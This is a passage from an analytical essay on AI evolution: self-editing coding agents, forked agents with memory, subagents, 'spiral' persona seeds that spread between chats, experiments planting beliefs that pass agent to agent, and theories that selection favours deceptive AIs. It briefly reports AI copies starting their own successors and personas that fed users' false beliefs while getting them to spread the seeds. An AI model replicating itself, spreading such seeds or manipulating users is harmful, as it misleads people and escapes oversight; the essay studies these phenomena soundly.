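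Later work supports the claim that an agent's score can be a poor guide to how much its children will improve more clearly than it supports judging agents by their descendants. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let several agents from each of four pools produce children under the same conditions. The highest scorer's children did not improve the most on average in any pool. But descendants' scores can also mislead. In one task in *Organon* (2026), an agent that controlled its own search rated each program by the program's own score or its best child's, whichever was higher. A candidate that scored 2.85× therefore still ranked below a parent that scored 1.13×, so the agent cut the weight of this rating to 5 per cent.

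### A unit of selection or a forecast

The Darwin Gödel Machine scores, chooses and edits single agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine pools results across a clade (an agent and its descendants), but it still edits one agent at a time and returns one agent at the end.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's clades can still arguably be called units of selection. If two agents have the same score, the one whose descendants have performed better is more likely to have another child, so contextual analysis would find a group effect. The search program also responds to the clade's record as a whole, which is roughly what Hull required of an interactor.

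However, this effect exists only because programmers wrote it into the selection rule. The next child gets its code from the chosen agent and nothing from that agent's descendants. If someone moved the agent to an empty archive, its next child should be just as good on average. The rule still selects an individual agent, using its descendants as evidence about its code, much as a breeder judges a bull by its daughters' milk.

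Clades are also hard to treat as competitors because they overlap. A new agent belongs to the clade of each of its ancestors, so its results change the records of all those clades. Like the model families on Hugging Face, clades can't have offspring. The pooled score is therefore better understood as a forecast for individual agents.

An agent's ability to produce good descendants may be heritable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tested this by making the procedure that proposes improvements part of the code an agent can edit. They evolved agents to review papers and design rewards for robots, then gave the evolved editing procedures 50 attempts to improve an agent that graded mathematics. The evolved procedures produced large gains, while the original procedure typically produced none. Nearly all of the benefit came from the editing procedure, not from the task-solving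 code transferred with it. Some of the gain may have been easy to achieve, since the original grader scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format.

### Groups as parents

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) call a group of agents the "fundamental unit of evolution". To form each group, the search program scores agents individually, with a bonus for solving unusual combinations of tasks, and takes the top two. Each agent can read the other's past code changes and test records before editing its own code. The two children then enter the archive separately.

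Sharing helped considerably. With the same models and a similar number of agents, the best agent from the shared search solved 71.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and 88.3 per cent of Polyglot tasks, compared with 56.7 and 68.3 per cent for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both systems switched to a stronger Claude model partway through, so the harness does not explain all of their improvement over the starting agent. Weng and colleagues identified nine tools that had driven the gains. The best agent from the shared search had eight of them, and the best from the Darwin Gödel Machine had five. The other four had arisen elsewhere in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, but an agent there could inherit tools only from its own ancestors.

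The algorithm does not support the claim that groups are units of selection. The next round ranks every agent afresh, so nothing keeps the two parents or their two children together. A group here resembles a couple in a sexual species. Both parents contribute to each child, but biologists don't treat the couple as a unit of selection, because the children go on to pair with others. For groups to be units, the program would have to score whole groups, keep each group's children together and let successful groups produce more new groups.

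Joint parenthood may not be the main source of the benefit. In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) used the same method of choosing parents but also drew on the records of every agent they had fully or partly tested, including those that could not become parents. An agent without descendants could therefore still influence later generations. With the same models and starting harness, this approach beat the group method by 3.2 percentage points on SWE-bench and 5.9 on Polyglot.

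In Liu, Liu and colleagues' *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), an agent can study how a member of another lineage handled a task and write its own version of a useful technique. The best agent solved 93.2 per cent of a set of Polyglot tasks with this option and 74.6 per cent when the researchers removed it. The program records the resulting child as the borrower's descendant. Because the program also chooses parents by pooled scores, the borrower's ancestors get credit for an improvement that came from another lineage.

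*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that makes several variants of one parent agent, then writes a single descendant that combines compatible mechanisms from them. Because each generation has only one successor, any selection is among mechanisms rather than whole agents. These mechanisms can outlast the agents that carry them, as Muon outlasted individual speedrun scripts.

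### Breeding by program

The self-editing agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine are scaffolded reproducers because they depend on an external search program to reproduce. They cannot alter the rules for choosing parents or keeping offspring, and if someone stopped the program, no agent would make another. In Palisade's run across four countries, by contrast, each copy of Qwen started its own successor.

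The agents still take an active part in their own reproduction. On SWE-bench, 51.3 per cent of children could still edit code when agents edited their own code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made all the edits. The improved agents thus seem to have been better at producing children that could reproduce in turn, although the program decided how many attempts each agent got.

A breeder's test can also reward the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare mathematical models of evolution and find that if the evaluator has the wrong target, trying more variants only brings agents to that target faster. Selection by actual reproductive success can correct the error, though perhaps slowly. An agent that had to spread unaided would face this kind of selection, since a high benchmark score would not help it if it couldn't find a server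 to run on.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets part of the test evolve as well. The agents include a code reviewer, whose judgments help decide which agents have children. A new reviewer replaces the old one only if it does better against a fixed standard, which includes patches (proposed code changes) that people have accepted or rejected. The program then deletes the results that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from different reviewers are not comparable.

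### Gains with current models

Iacob and colleagues tested their system with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a newer programming benchmark. The table shows the percentage of unseen tasks solved at three settings for how much the model reasons.

| Harness | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 68.8 | 76.8 | 83.0 |
| Evolved with the Huxley-Gödel method | 75.0 | 78.6 | 82.1 |
| Evolved with a changing reviewer | 82.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

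The best evolved harness adds 13.3 points at low reasoning effort but only 2.7 at high effort, where the Huxley-Gödel harness is slightly worse than the standard one. Both searches ran at low effort, so the harnesses may have adapted to a model that reasons little. Extra reasoning may also provide some of the same benefits as a better harness.

Average scores can hide losses, too. In *Beneath the Surface*, the researchers used four methods to evolve 16 agents with GPT-5.4 and ran each agent eight times on every task. Average success rose for 11 of the 16, by at most 6.6 points. All 16 solved some tasks that their starting agent had never solved, but failed all eight runs of others that it had sometimes solved. One agent improved its average by 5.2 points but could no longer solve ten tasks that its starting agent had sometimes solved.

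## Agents forked with their memory, and the subagents they start

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents passed on code that they had edited. Many agents in everyday use don't edit their own code but keep notes about their work, and copying such an agent with its notes produces a second agent with the same past.

OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal agent on one's own computer, is a well-documented example. An OpenClaw agent carries information from one conversation to the next in a folder of text files called its workspace, whereas a GPT-4o conversation without memory leaves nothing for the next one. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, separate files hold the agent's operating instructions, its personality and tone, and its name. Others describe the user, log each day's work and store long-term memories. The user can edit all of these files, and the agent adds to them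 as it works. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from the university research group Bau Lab, describes agents that install tools, fix bugs and write down what they learn.

### What a fork copies and what it shares

People can fork an OpenClaw agent in two ways. They can fork a session, which is one continuing conversation with the agent. This starts a second session with a copy of the conversation so far, according to OpenClaw's *Session keys, ids, and transcript events*. They can also clone the workspace and assign the copy to a second agent. OpenClaw describes cloning as a way to move an agent to a new machine, but if the old agent keeps running, the result is a fork.

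| Part of the agent | After forking a session | After cloning the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No new copy; both sessions use the same model unless someone picks another | No new copy; the second agent's settings name its model |
| Conversation so far | Separate copies | Stays with the original |
| Instructions and personality | Shared | Separate copies |
| Long-term memory | Shared | Separate copies |
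| Credentials | Shared | Stay with the original |
| Tools | Same agent's settings | Separate copies of skills kept in the workspace; permissions come from the second agent's settings |

An operator can also copy the database of old conversations to the second agent. This passes on the first agent's model logins too, because they are in the same file.

Forking a session therefore does little to separate the branches. If one branch adds a long-term memory, the other can read it later. Anthropic similarly warns that a fork in its own agent software copies the conversation but not the files, so each branch can see the other's edits. Two such branches resemble strawberry plants still joined by a runner. Cloning the workspace separates them, and each agent then learns on its own.

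### Fission or budding

Bacteria reproduce by fission, in which a cell grows and splits into two halves, neither of which is clearly the parent. Baker's yeast reproduces by budding, in which a small daughter cell grows on the side of the mother and breaks off, leaving a scar. The mother ages and stops dividing after twenty or thirty daughters, while each daughter usually starts with a nearly full lifespan.

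In OpenClaw's records, forking a session looks like budding, because the original keeps its identifier and the new session gets its own identifier and a note of its parent. But fission better describes what happens to everything the agent remembers. The two sessions contain the same conversation, and the original hasn't aged, because text doesn't wear out. If someone swapped the identifiers, each session would carry on much as before.

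Budding fits a cloned workspace better in one respect. The original keeps its accounts, logins and place in the user's chat app, while the copy has the same past but starts without any of these.

OpenClaw also lets users fork a session from an earlier message, and the new branch gets only the history before that message. The common ancestor is the agent as it was at that point, and the original has since had experiences that the new branch lacks. Biologists do something similar when they thaw bacteria frozen years ago and grow them beside their modern descendants.

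### An agent with two forks

Suppose an agent called Wren keeps the accounts of a small theatre, North. On day 60 the owner buys a second theatre, South, and clones Wren's workspace to make an agent for it. On day 150 the owner opens a café and clones the South agent. By day 180 the three agents remember different things:

| Memory entry | Learned by | North | South | Café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
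| The auditor wants dates in full | Wren, day 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| School groups pay a term late | South, day 90 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds clear on Fridays | North, day 100 | Yes | No | No |
| Volunteers' travel is taxable (wrong) | South, day 120 | No | Corrected on day 160 | Yes |
| The bakery discounts early payment | Café, day 170 | No | No | Yes |

Each copy inherits its source's memory as it was at the time of the fork, including any mistakes. South corrected its error ten days after the café's agent split off, so that agent never received the correction. If the owner had forked a session instead, both branches would have had access to the correction through a shared memory file, rather than by inheritance.

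The error also spread for a reason unrelated to its content. The owner copied South, perhaps because it handled school groups well, and the copy included the note about travel. This is hitchhiking, which also happens when people copy a whole weight file to get one trait.

### Merged memories

OpenClaw does not combine workspaces itself, but it normally makes each new one a Git repository. Git records changes to a set of files and can merge two versions by comparing them with their latest common ancestor. South has changed the entry about travel since day 150 and the café's agent has not, so Git would keep South's correction. If both had changed the same line differently, a person would have to choose.

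An agent made by merging two agents' memories would have two parents, like a merged model. Text is easier to merge than weights, because a note about refunds means the same thing wherever it appears in the file. But a merged memory may become too long to use in full. Anthropic reports that when a subagent of its coding agent, Claude Code, starts, the software loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of any memory file it has. Entries beyond that limit would still pass to every copy but would often have no effect.

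### A new model under the same memory

Now suppose the owner switches all three agents to a different company's model. Every memory entry survives, but none of the old weights are still in use. If we identify agents by their weights, three agents have stopped and three unrelated ones have taken over their files, whereas if we go by memory, the same three agents are still running and the café's agent still descends from Wren.

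The memory files seem the better guide to descent here, because they carry the differences between the three agents. The files are scaffolded reproducers that need a model to read them. Changing the model is rather like a virus moving to a new host species, in that the same file can have different effects. A note to check every total twice helps a careless model but only slows down a careful one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best harness likewise helped some models much more than others.

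The choice of model can be heritable. A forked session keeps its parent's model unless someone names another, so if an operator has moved one line of sessions to a new model, later forks in that line will use it too. These forks inherit the model's name, not its weights. Cloning a workspace doesn't copy the name, because that setting is stored outside the workspace.

### Counting individuals and generations

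The number of individuals that have existed by day 180 depends on what counts as an individual. The last row below applies if the owner has turned on OpenClaw's daily reset, which starts a new session each day, and each session reads notes left by the previous one.

| What counts as an individual | Individuals so far | Existing on day 180 | Generations after the first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A set of weights | 1 | 1 | 0 |
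| An agent with its own memory, if forks are buds | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| An agent with its own memory, if forks are fissions | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| A daily session | 330 | 3 | 179 |

Under budding, Wren is still alive as the North agent. Under fission, Wren ended on day 60 and the first South agent ended on day 150, so the total is two individuals higher than under budding.

The budding count depends on which folder the owner moves. Suppose the owner had moved the original folder to South on day 60 and left the clone at North. The café's agent would then be a child of the original instead of a grandchild, and there would be one generation after the first instead of two, even though all three agents could still have exactly the same memories. Fission gives two generations either way, which is a good reason to prefer it for studying what the agents inherit.

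The sessions in the last row also have ancestors, unlike memoryless conversations, because Monday's session can write a note that changes what Tuesday's session does. But only the two forks increased the number of lines of descent. A single agent's sessions follow one another without multiplying, so they are more like stages in one life than a population.

### Why acquired memory is inherited

Animals mostly don't pass on changes they acquire during their lives, though Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a naturalist who wrote before Darwin, believed they did. Exercise builds up a blacksmith's arms, but it doesn't change the cells that produce eggs or sperm.

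Wren's memory has no such separation. The owner copies the same file that Wren edits while working, so both branches inherit anything Wren wrote down before the fork.

Bacteria inherit some acquired states in much the same way. A cell that has begun making the proteins for digesting lactose shares them between its two daughters, which can then use lactose straight away.

Lo and Zhao calculate how much difference this kind of inheritance could make. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and a random event decides which action succeeds for the whole population. Only those who chose it have offspring. A lineage whose members always chose the action more likely to succeed would die out the first time the other action succeeded. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action equals the probability that the action succeeds.

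The probability for one action then changes from 40 to 60 per cent. At that moment, one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. Under Darwinian inheritance nobody's behaviour changes, so the population adapts only as the descendants of these rare individuals become common. Under Lamarckian inheritance, everyone else also closes a fixed share λ of the remaining gap in each generation and passes on the result:

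new behaviour = old behaviour + λ × (best behaviour − old behaviour)

If λ is 0.1, the gap shrinks by a tenth each generation, so about a tenth of it is left after 22 generations (0.9²² ≈ 0.1). The growth lost to bad behaviour is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so by then it has fallen to about 1 per cent of its original level. In the simulations, Darwinian inheritance took about 145 generations to get that far.

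However, learning is not always faster. The parameter λ combines how much individuals learn with how faithfully they pass it on, and when it was 0.01, the Lamarckian population needed 223 generations. Cloning an agent's folder copies its notes exactly, so forked agents are more likely to fall short in what they learn and write down.

The model doesn't describe Wren's descendants very closely. It assumes that all members of the learning lineage learn the same thing, and in its basic version, learning always moves them in the right direction. But Wren's branches learned different things, and one of those things was false.

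Still, the model shows that a line of forks could keep improving without selection among them, through the second term of Price's equation alone. Selection would add to the gain only if agents with certain memories left more copies than other agents did.

OpenClaw's documentation shows what each copy starts with, but not how differently the copies then behave. Lo and Zhao's figures come from theory and simulation. To test directly whether the differences are heritable, researchers could fork one agent, let the branches learn different things, and fork each branch several more times. If the differences are heritable, copies from the same branch should perform more alike on new tasks than copies from different branches. Researchers could then count how many more copies users made of each branch.

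### Subagents as body cells and workers

Agents also start other agents that are not intended as successors. A subagent in OpenClaw or Claude Code typically receives a task description, works on it in its own conversation, returns the result and stops. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* described a subagent as loading the main agent's personality and instructions but not its long-term memory file.

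Such a subagent resembles a body cell or a worker bee. Godfrey-Smith calls body cells partly "de-Darwinized", because one cell's advantage over another has little long-term effect unless the cell is in the germ line. A subagent may find a quicker way to search a set of files, but the next one starts without it unless somebody saves the method. If the main agent records the method in its own memory, it benefits from the subagent's work as a colony benefits from the food that a sterile worker brings home.

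The comparison with body cells is limited because cells in one body have nearly the same genome, while a subagent can have different weights from the agent that started it. For example, when a subscriber's main conversation in Claude Code runs on Anthropic's Fable model, the built-in search subagent usually runs on Opus.

### What would make a subagent an offspring

A subagent would count as offspring in an evolving population only if it started successors of its own and the changes it acquired lasted and were passed on to them.

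In May 2026, OpenClaw's subagents could not start other subagents by default. By September, according to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, they could form chains five levels deep, and only those at the fifth level could not start more. Because such a line has a fixed end, it matches Dawkins's description of a dead-end replicator. Cancelling a subagent also stops everything below it, so its successors depend on it. In most of these chains, only the task passes down to the next level, and the results pass back up.

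A user can give a Claude Code subagent a memory folder that each run reads and adds to, so changes from one run carry over to the next. If there is only one folder, a single agent improves over time and nothing reproduces. But Anthropic recommends storing the folder with a project's other files, which lets colleagues share it through version control. If several colleagues copied the folder and let their versions diverge, the subagent's memory would have offspring, though people would be doing the copying.

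Other subagents inherit their parent's whole conversation but still finish once they deliver a result. In August 2026, Claude Code began letting Claude start these forked subagents by default (Anthropic, *Week 33 · August 10–14, 2026*, 2026). OpenClaw offers the same option, but if the parent's conversation is longer than about 100,000 tokens, the subagent starts with an empty one (OpenClaw, *Sub-agent tool reference*).

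The best candidate for an offspring is a subagent that OpenClaw starts as a permanent session with a copy of its parent's conversation. Users can return to it for months and fork it again, and each new fork inherits what the subagent has learned by then. The subagent is still only partly separate from its parent, because they share memory files.

Even an ordinary subagent may leave descendants. OpenClaw keeps its transcript after the work is done, so someone could use that text to start a new agent.

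## Personas carried between models: the spiral personas of 2025

In spring 2025, ChatGPT users began posting texts meant to produce a particular kind of character in other people's chats. These characters claimed to have awakened, talked constantly about spirals and recursion, and decorated their messages with alchemical symbols. Adele Lopez (2025) named them spiral personas in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. Lopez called most of them parasitic because they encouraged their users' false beliefs while those users helped to create more of them.

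If each persona gave rise to the next, personas can reproduce without anyone copying weights. But a model might also produce the same character repeatedly with nothing passing between chats.

### How Lopez found the cases

Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand and recorded 115 cases. Lopez guessed that the total was somewhere between about 2,000 people and tens of thousands. In a typical case, a user reported in April 2025 that ChatGPT had "awakened", then posted manifestos on the persona's behalf, and by summer was posting mostly text the AI had written. Nearly all the cases involved GPT-4o at first, though users often moved their personas to other companies' models.

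They copied two kinds of text, seeds and spores. A seed is a short prompt, often written to look like computer code, that evokes this type of character. A spore is a longer file that defines one specific persona so it can reappear in a new chat or another model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a character with the right manner.

This is good evidence that the personas existed and that people passed prompts around, but much weaker evidence of descent. Lopez searched for accounts that fitted a pattern, which guarantees some likeness among them. The search turned up few transcripts of the chats in which personas first appeared, so in most cases we can't tell whether the user had pasted in someone else's seed. Lopez also judged the seeds' success by eye, without comparing them with other mystical-sounding prompts.

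### The text as a replicator

The case for descent starts from a cycle in which a user pastes a seed into a chat, the resulting persona helps write a new seed, the user posts it, and a stranger pastes it into another chat. One commenter on Lopez's post called this a virus made of language, with both models and people as hosts. A seed would be a scaffolded reproducer, because it relies on the model to turn the text into a character and on people to carry the text from place to place. Seeds also meet Lewontin's conditions, since they differ from one another, people repost some more than others, and a reposted seed keeps its wording.

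*Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to these cases, argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information and that the persona is only a symptom. In Hull's terms, the persona is the interactor, because users respond to the character they talk to, and their response affects whether they post the text that produced it. The persona thus helps the pattern spread, as a cough helps spread the virus that causes it. The essay concludes that a kind and sincere persona can still belong to a pattern that spreads at its users' expense.

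Once a persona's user starts posting, the interactor becomes the user and persona together. Lopez describes the two as writing jointly, and other people on Reddit encounter their posts. Moderators who delete those posts, or readers who copy a seed from them, are responding to the pair.

Another commenter objected that this way of talking leaves out why people spread the texts. Many users apparently believed that they were helping a sentient being in trouble. The commenter compared ignoring this to describing Christianity as an unusual text that gets people to copy it, without mentioning what Christians believe. Seeds could still be replicators, since berries also spread because of what birds like to eat. But the theory lacks an account of which features of a seed make people repost it, and without one nobody can predict which seeds will spread.

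It is also unclear how much a copied text passes on. Lopez gave several models a persona's message made of emojis and symbols and asked what it meant. Some of the translations shared a rough theme, that thought should not be confined. Kimi K2 read it as practical advice about writing down ideas, and Claude Sonnet 4 usually found no meaning in it. A spore in plain English presumably passes on more. One commenter, who was the only judge of the likeness, reported that a short text had recreated the same persona in GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though OpenAI's reasoning models tended to drop the character.

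### The same character without any copying

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' testing, describes an experiment in which two instances of Opus 4 talked to each other with almost no instructions. In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By 30 turns, most had moved on to gratitude, cosmic unity and Sanskrit, which Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of a set of 200 such conversations, 96 times on average. A spiral emoji appeared in 16.5 per cent of them, and one conversation contained it 2,725 times.

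Nobody carried text from one of these conversations to the next, yet a researcher who ran such experiments recalled in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that they all followed nearly the same path. They were alike because they came from the same weights, so they were at most siblings. Two GPT-4o personas that both talk about spirals could be siblings in the same sense, even if one user never saw the other's posts.

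The most common topic also varies between models. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a digest of later tests of this kind, consciousness was the main topic in about 72 per cent of Sonnet 4's conversations with itself and 35 per cent of Opus 4's. Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself, and Opus 4.6 discussed whether it was putting on a performance.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the exchanges to a game in which an AI copies a picture, then copies the copy, and so on, which usually ends in the same sort of caricature. A slight bias at each step is enough to produce this. If each reply is a little more spiritual than the last, most conversations will end up in the same place after thirty turns, wherever they began.

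*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory that explains why a weak cue might be enough. It proposes that a model learns to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional heroes and robots from stories, while it learns to predict text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant, but the others remain available. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this accounts for.

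On this view, a seed may only need to select a character the model already contains. If a model could play a thousand equally likely characters, choosing one would take log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, roughly the information in two random letters. The character's vocabulary, opinions and favourite symbols would all come from the weights. *Persona Parasitology* and commenters on Lopez's post both suggest a comparison with prions, since a prion makes a protein misfold into a shape it could already take. By Godfrey-Smith's definition of a replicate, the seed would be responsible for which character appeared but not for most of what the two characters have in common.

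Some of Lopez's own evidence supports this. Several users were upset to find that other people's personas had produced "their" insights, and they suspected theft. Lopez took this as a sign that the main themes had usually arisen independently.

The timing fits either explanation. Cases increased suddenly in early April 2025, soon after an update to GPT-4o, and dwindled after OpenAI first withdrew the model that August. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* argued that new cases stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone, so the behaviour must have come from that model and not from a personality that could move between models. But a virus also spreads suddenly when it finds a suitable host and declines when that host dies out.

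### Planting a difference

To test whether a persona descended from an earlier one or arose again independently, researchers can plant a variation in one persona and see whether it turns up downstream more often than in controls. The variation should be something the model would hardly ever produce unprompted.

Suppose researchers write two seeds for an awakened character that differ only in the character's emblem, which is a heron in one and a lighthouse in the other. Neither seed mentions spirals. In each round, the model writes a new seed for a fresh chat. A control line starts from an ordinary request for a poem. The invented figures below are the separate percentages of chats that mention herons, lighthouses and spirals after five rounds.

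| Starting text | Heron | Lighthouse | Spiral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heron seed | 60 | 1 | 70 |
| Lighthouse seed | 2 | 55 | 72 |
| Request for a poem | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The heron is inherited, because it is common only among the heron seed's descendants. The spiral isn't inherited, because either seed brings it out and it would appear just as often if the lines had no common history. A persona can therefore inherit some traits and develop others independently. This means the spirals may be the worst evidence that these personas are related, even though they made the personas so recognisable.

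In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments, planting beliefs in AI agents and tracking them from agent to agent. One belief was devotion to whale welfare. Others concerned AI rights, AI supremacy over people, or the dominance of a particular country. A language model repeatedly rewrote the seed texts, and a program kept the versions that spread best.

In the first experiment, six agents shared a software project. One of them had the seed in its instructions and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as a convert only if it clearly advocated the belief in its memory file at the end. In a team running on Claude Haiku 4.5, agents that were supposed to be writing ordinary code started planning software to interpret the clicks of sperm whales, and agents that had begun without the seed passed the idea on to others. The content came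 from the seed, since whales were unlikely to come up by chance and teams with other seeds took up other causes.

Much of that spread came directly from the first agent, and the spread fell sharply when that agent could reach only one other. A second experiment tested copies of copies. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost the conversation, keeping only what they had saved in files. Each newly converted agent then met a fresh one, for up to ten steps. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as a carrier if its files held something likely to be passed on, even if the original belief was gone. They tested for the belief separately by asking questions that let the agent express it.

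Some seeds kept their message nearly intact over many steps, but others spread just as well while gradually losing theirs. A seed about the rights of AI systems turned into a general practice of treating the next agent as real. Another, about dependence on American technology, became a document about dependence on Linux and a common type of processor. The agents reworded what they received and mixed it with the default personality in their own files.

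The seeds that lasted best included instructions to copy part of the text word for word, which made inheritance more accurate because agents didn't reword that part. Hintze's populations also moved towards exact copying, but the pressure there came from failed offspring. Here, the researchers' program also rewarded seeds for keeping their message.

The same experiments also support the rival explanation. Whatever the planted belief, talk of consciousness, persistence, resonance and echoes kept appearing in the successful seeds and the agents they converted, as did science-fiction role-play. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this recurring pattern a "viral persona". It corresponds to the spirals in the invented example, while the whales correspond to the heron. Some of the similarity may come from the language model that rewrote the seeds, because its habits would show up in all of them.

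These results show that agents can pass on a planted belief, but the seeds had been bred to do so. When the researchers tried the method on an imitation social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message, it failed to produce a successful seed. They also found several attempts at such spread on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, but none was very successful. A short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all transmission in their tests. The spiral personas also depended on people to carry the text, and these experiments included no people.

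### The return through training data

Text from a persona can also reach later models when developers collect web pages for training. Many of the manifestos Lopez found were meant to reach later models this way. Lopez does not document whether they did, so evidence that personas can spread through training data has to come from other characters.

In the clearest case, about 150,000 transcripts from a published Anthropic study accidentally ended up in Claude Opus 4's training data. In the study's scenario, a fictional chicken producer called Jones Foods was involved in training the model, but the transcripts didn't include the instructions that explained the fiction. An early checkpoint sometimes behaved as if the story were true. In reply to "How are you?", it reasoned that it had to put the interests of Jones Foods first. The behavior was most common when the prompt used the study's unusual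 format or asked about animal welfare.

Jones Foods is the same kind of evidence as the heron, since a model would not invent that name together with those instructions. Anthropic largely removed the behaviour by training the model to answer the study's prompts in the same way as Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that the transcripts had not influenced. It also began adding machine-readable markers to the transcripts it publishes, so that developers can exclude those transcripts from future training data. Its small follow-up experiments suggested that the transcripts had not changed the model's behaviour more broadly.

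A more famous example is Sydney, the code name for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which caused a stir in early 2023 with its apparent sincerity and unusual attitude to people. Microsoft soon changed the system, but transcripts, blog posts and news stories about Sydney stayed online. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, had 12 models write fables about pairs of animals under three conditions: with no system prompt, with Bing's original long prompt, and with only the words "You are Sydney". With six topics and 21 pairs of animals, this produced 4,536 texts, including a few refusals.

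The three-word prompt contains little besides a name, so anything specific to Sydney has to come from the weights. Milička and Bednářová give repetition as an example. The original Sydney often repeated nearly identical phrases, probably because of a fault in how Bing selected words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not have this fault, but it wrote the same way when prompted to be Sydney.

That is suggestive, but it rests on an example rather than a count. Parallel phrases are also common in fairy tales, so the test would be whether they appear more often under "You are Sydney" than with no prompt, which the corpus makes it possible to check. The corpus also includes GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which could serve as a further control because only the newer models were trained after Sydney became famous.

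A persona can reappear in a later model through descriptions of it as well as through its own words. Marks and colleagues report that Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Marks and colleagues also report that Tice and colleagues (2026) added extra descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to one model's training text and of AI systems behaving well to another's. The first finished assistant behaved worse than the second. News stories about Sydney could therefore have shaped later versions of the character as much as its transcripts did, and those versions may resemble the Sydney of the news stories more than the original.

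Text that any developer can use is part of the environment for models, but personas can descend through it. If Sydney's transcripts lead another company's model to reproduce Sydney's habits, the new Sydney descends from the old one even though the two models are unrelated. Milička and Bednářová have released their fables under a permissive licence, so a future model may learn its Sydney partly from these copies.

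### Personas in weights and personas in prompts

A persona that comes from training and one that comes from a prompt may be much the same thing inside a model. Chen and colleagues (2025) found patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as flattery, and both prompts and training could strengthen or weaken the same patterns. But the two kinds of persona are inherited in different ways.

| | Persona trained into weights | Persona carried by a prompt |
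|---|---|---|
| How it is copied | Someone copies or fine-tunes the weight file | Someone copies the text |
| Where it appears | In every conversation on those weights, unless a prompt overrides it | Only in conversations that receive the text |
| Can it move to an unrelated model? | Only through training on its outputs or on descriptions of it | Yes, if that model will play the part |
| How changes are passed on | Further training | Rewriting the text |

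GPT-4o's ordinary warm manner was a persona of the first kind. A spiral persona was usually a mixture, since the user's spore supplied a name and a history while GPT-4o's weights supplied much of the style. A user who pasted the spore into another model kept the name and history but lost some of the style.

A trained persona can also resist one introduced by a prompt. When Milička and Bednářová gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the original Bing instructions, it replied that it was Claude and not Sydney, but still wrote the fable.

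Personas can move between weights and text. When a chatbot writes a spore, it turns a character that depends partly on its weights into text. Subliminal learning can move a preference the other way, from a teacher's prompt into a student's weights. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) counts the preference as transferred only if it is stronger in the student than in both the original model and a control student whose teacher had no such prompt. By that standard, the basic method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models.

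The two forms also change at very different speeds. A user can edit a prompt and see the effect within a minute, while text that enters training data may have no effect until a company releases its next model. *Persona Parasitology* therefore predicts that prompts will adapt faster. It also predicts that different strains will specialise, some in long private relationships with users and others in spreading quickly through public posts. Its test was whether this specialisation had begun by late 2026. It says that if the personas still all looked alike, that would be evidence against strong selection.

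## What theories of AI evolution take the unit to be, and who benefits

The forecast that personas will split into specialised strains is about pieces of text. Other writers have made broader predictions about the evolution of AI, including a warning that it will produce selfish machines. Such predictions depend on what reproduces. Writers differ on what that is, and some assume an answer without discussing it.

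### Designs, products, programs and components

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the best-known warning, that competition among companies and armed forces will favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power. He applies Lewontin's conditions to "AI agents" but also writes of "designs" that spread or perish. He replaces heredity with retention, which holds if new AIs copy, learn from or are influenced by earlier ones in any way. The paper does not settle what reproduces since, in his view, "retention does not require reproduction."

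Suppose a company studies a rival's popular assistant and trains its own from random weights to behave the same way. Hendrycks would count this as the spread of the rival's design. Dalla Riva, whose unit is the whole trained model, would count the new assistant as a descendant only if it inherited substantial structure. Hendrycks points out that Price's equation requires only similarity between generations, not copying. But using the equation also means counting each parent's offspring, and it is hard to assign an assistant to a parent if its developer imitated five rivals.

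The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, see such borrowing as a reason to doubt that natural selection explains much about AI. They follow Godfrey-Smith in treating evolution as more or less Darwinian, depending on how faithful the copying is, how much passes between unrelated lines and how far intelligent agents direct the changes. Their unit is roughly the AI system as a product, and by its "reproduction" they mean people's decisions about which systems to develop, approve and release. They note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly varied copies of itself.

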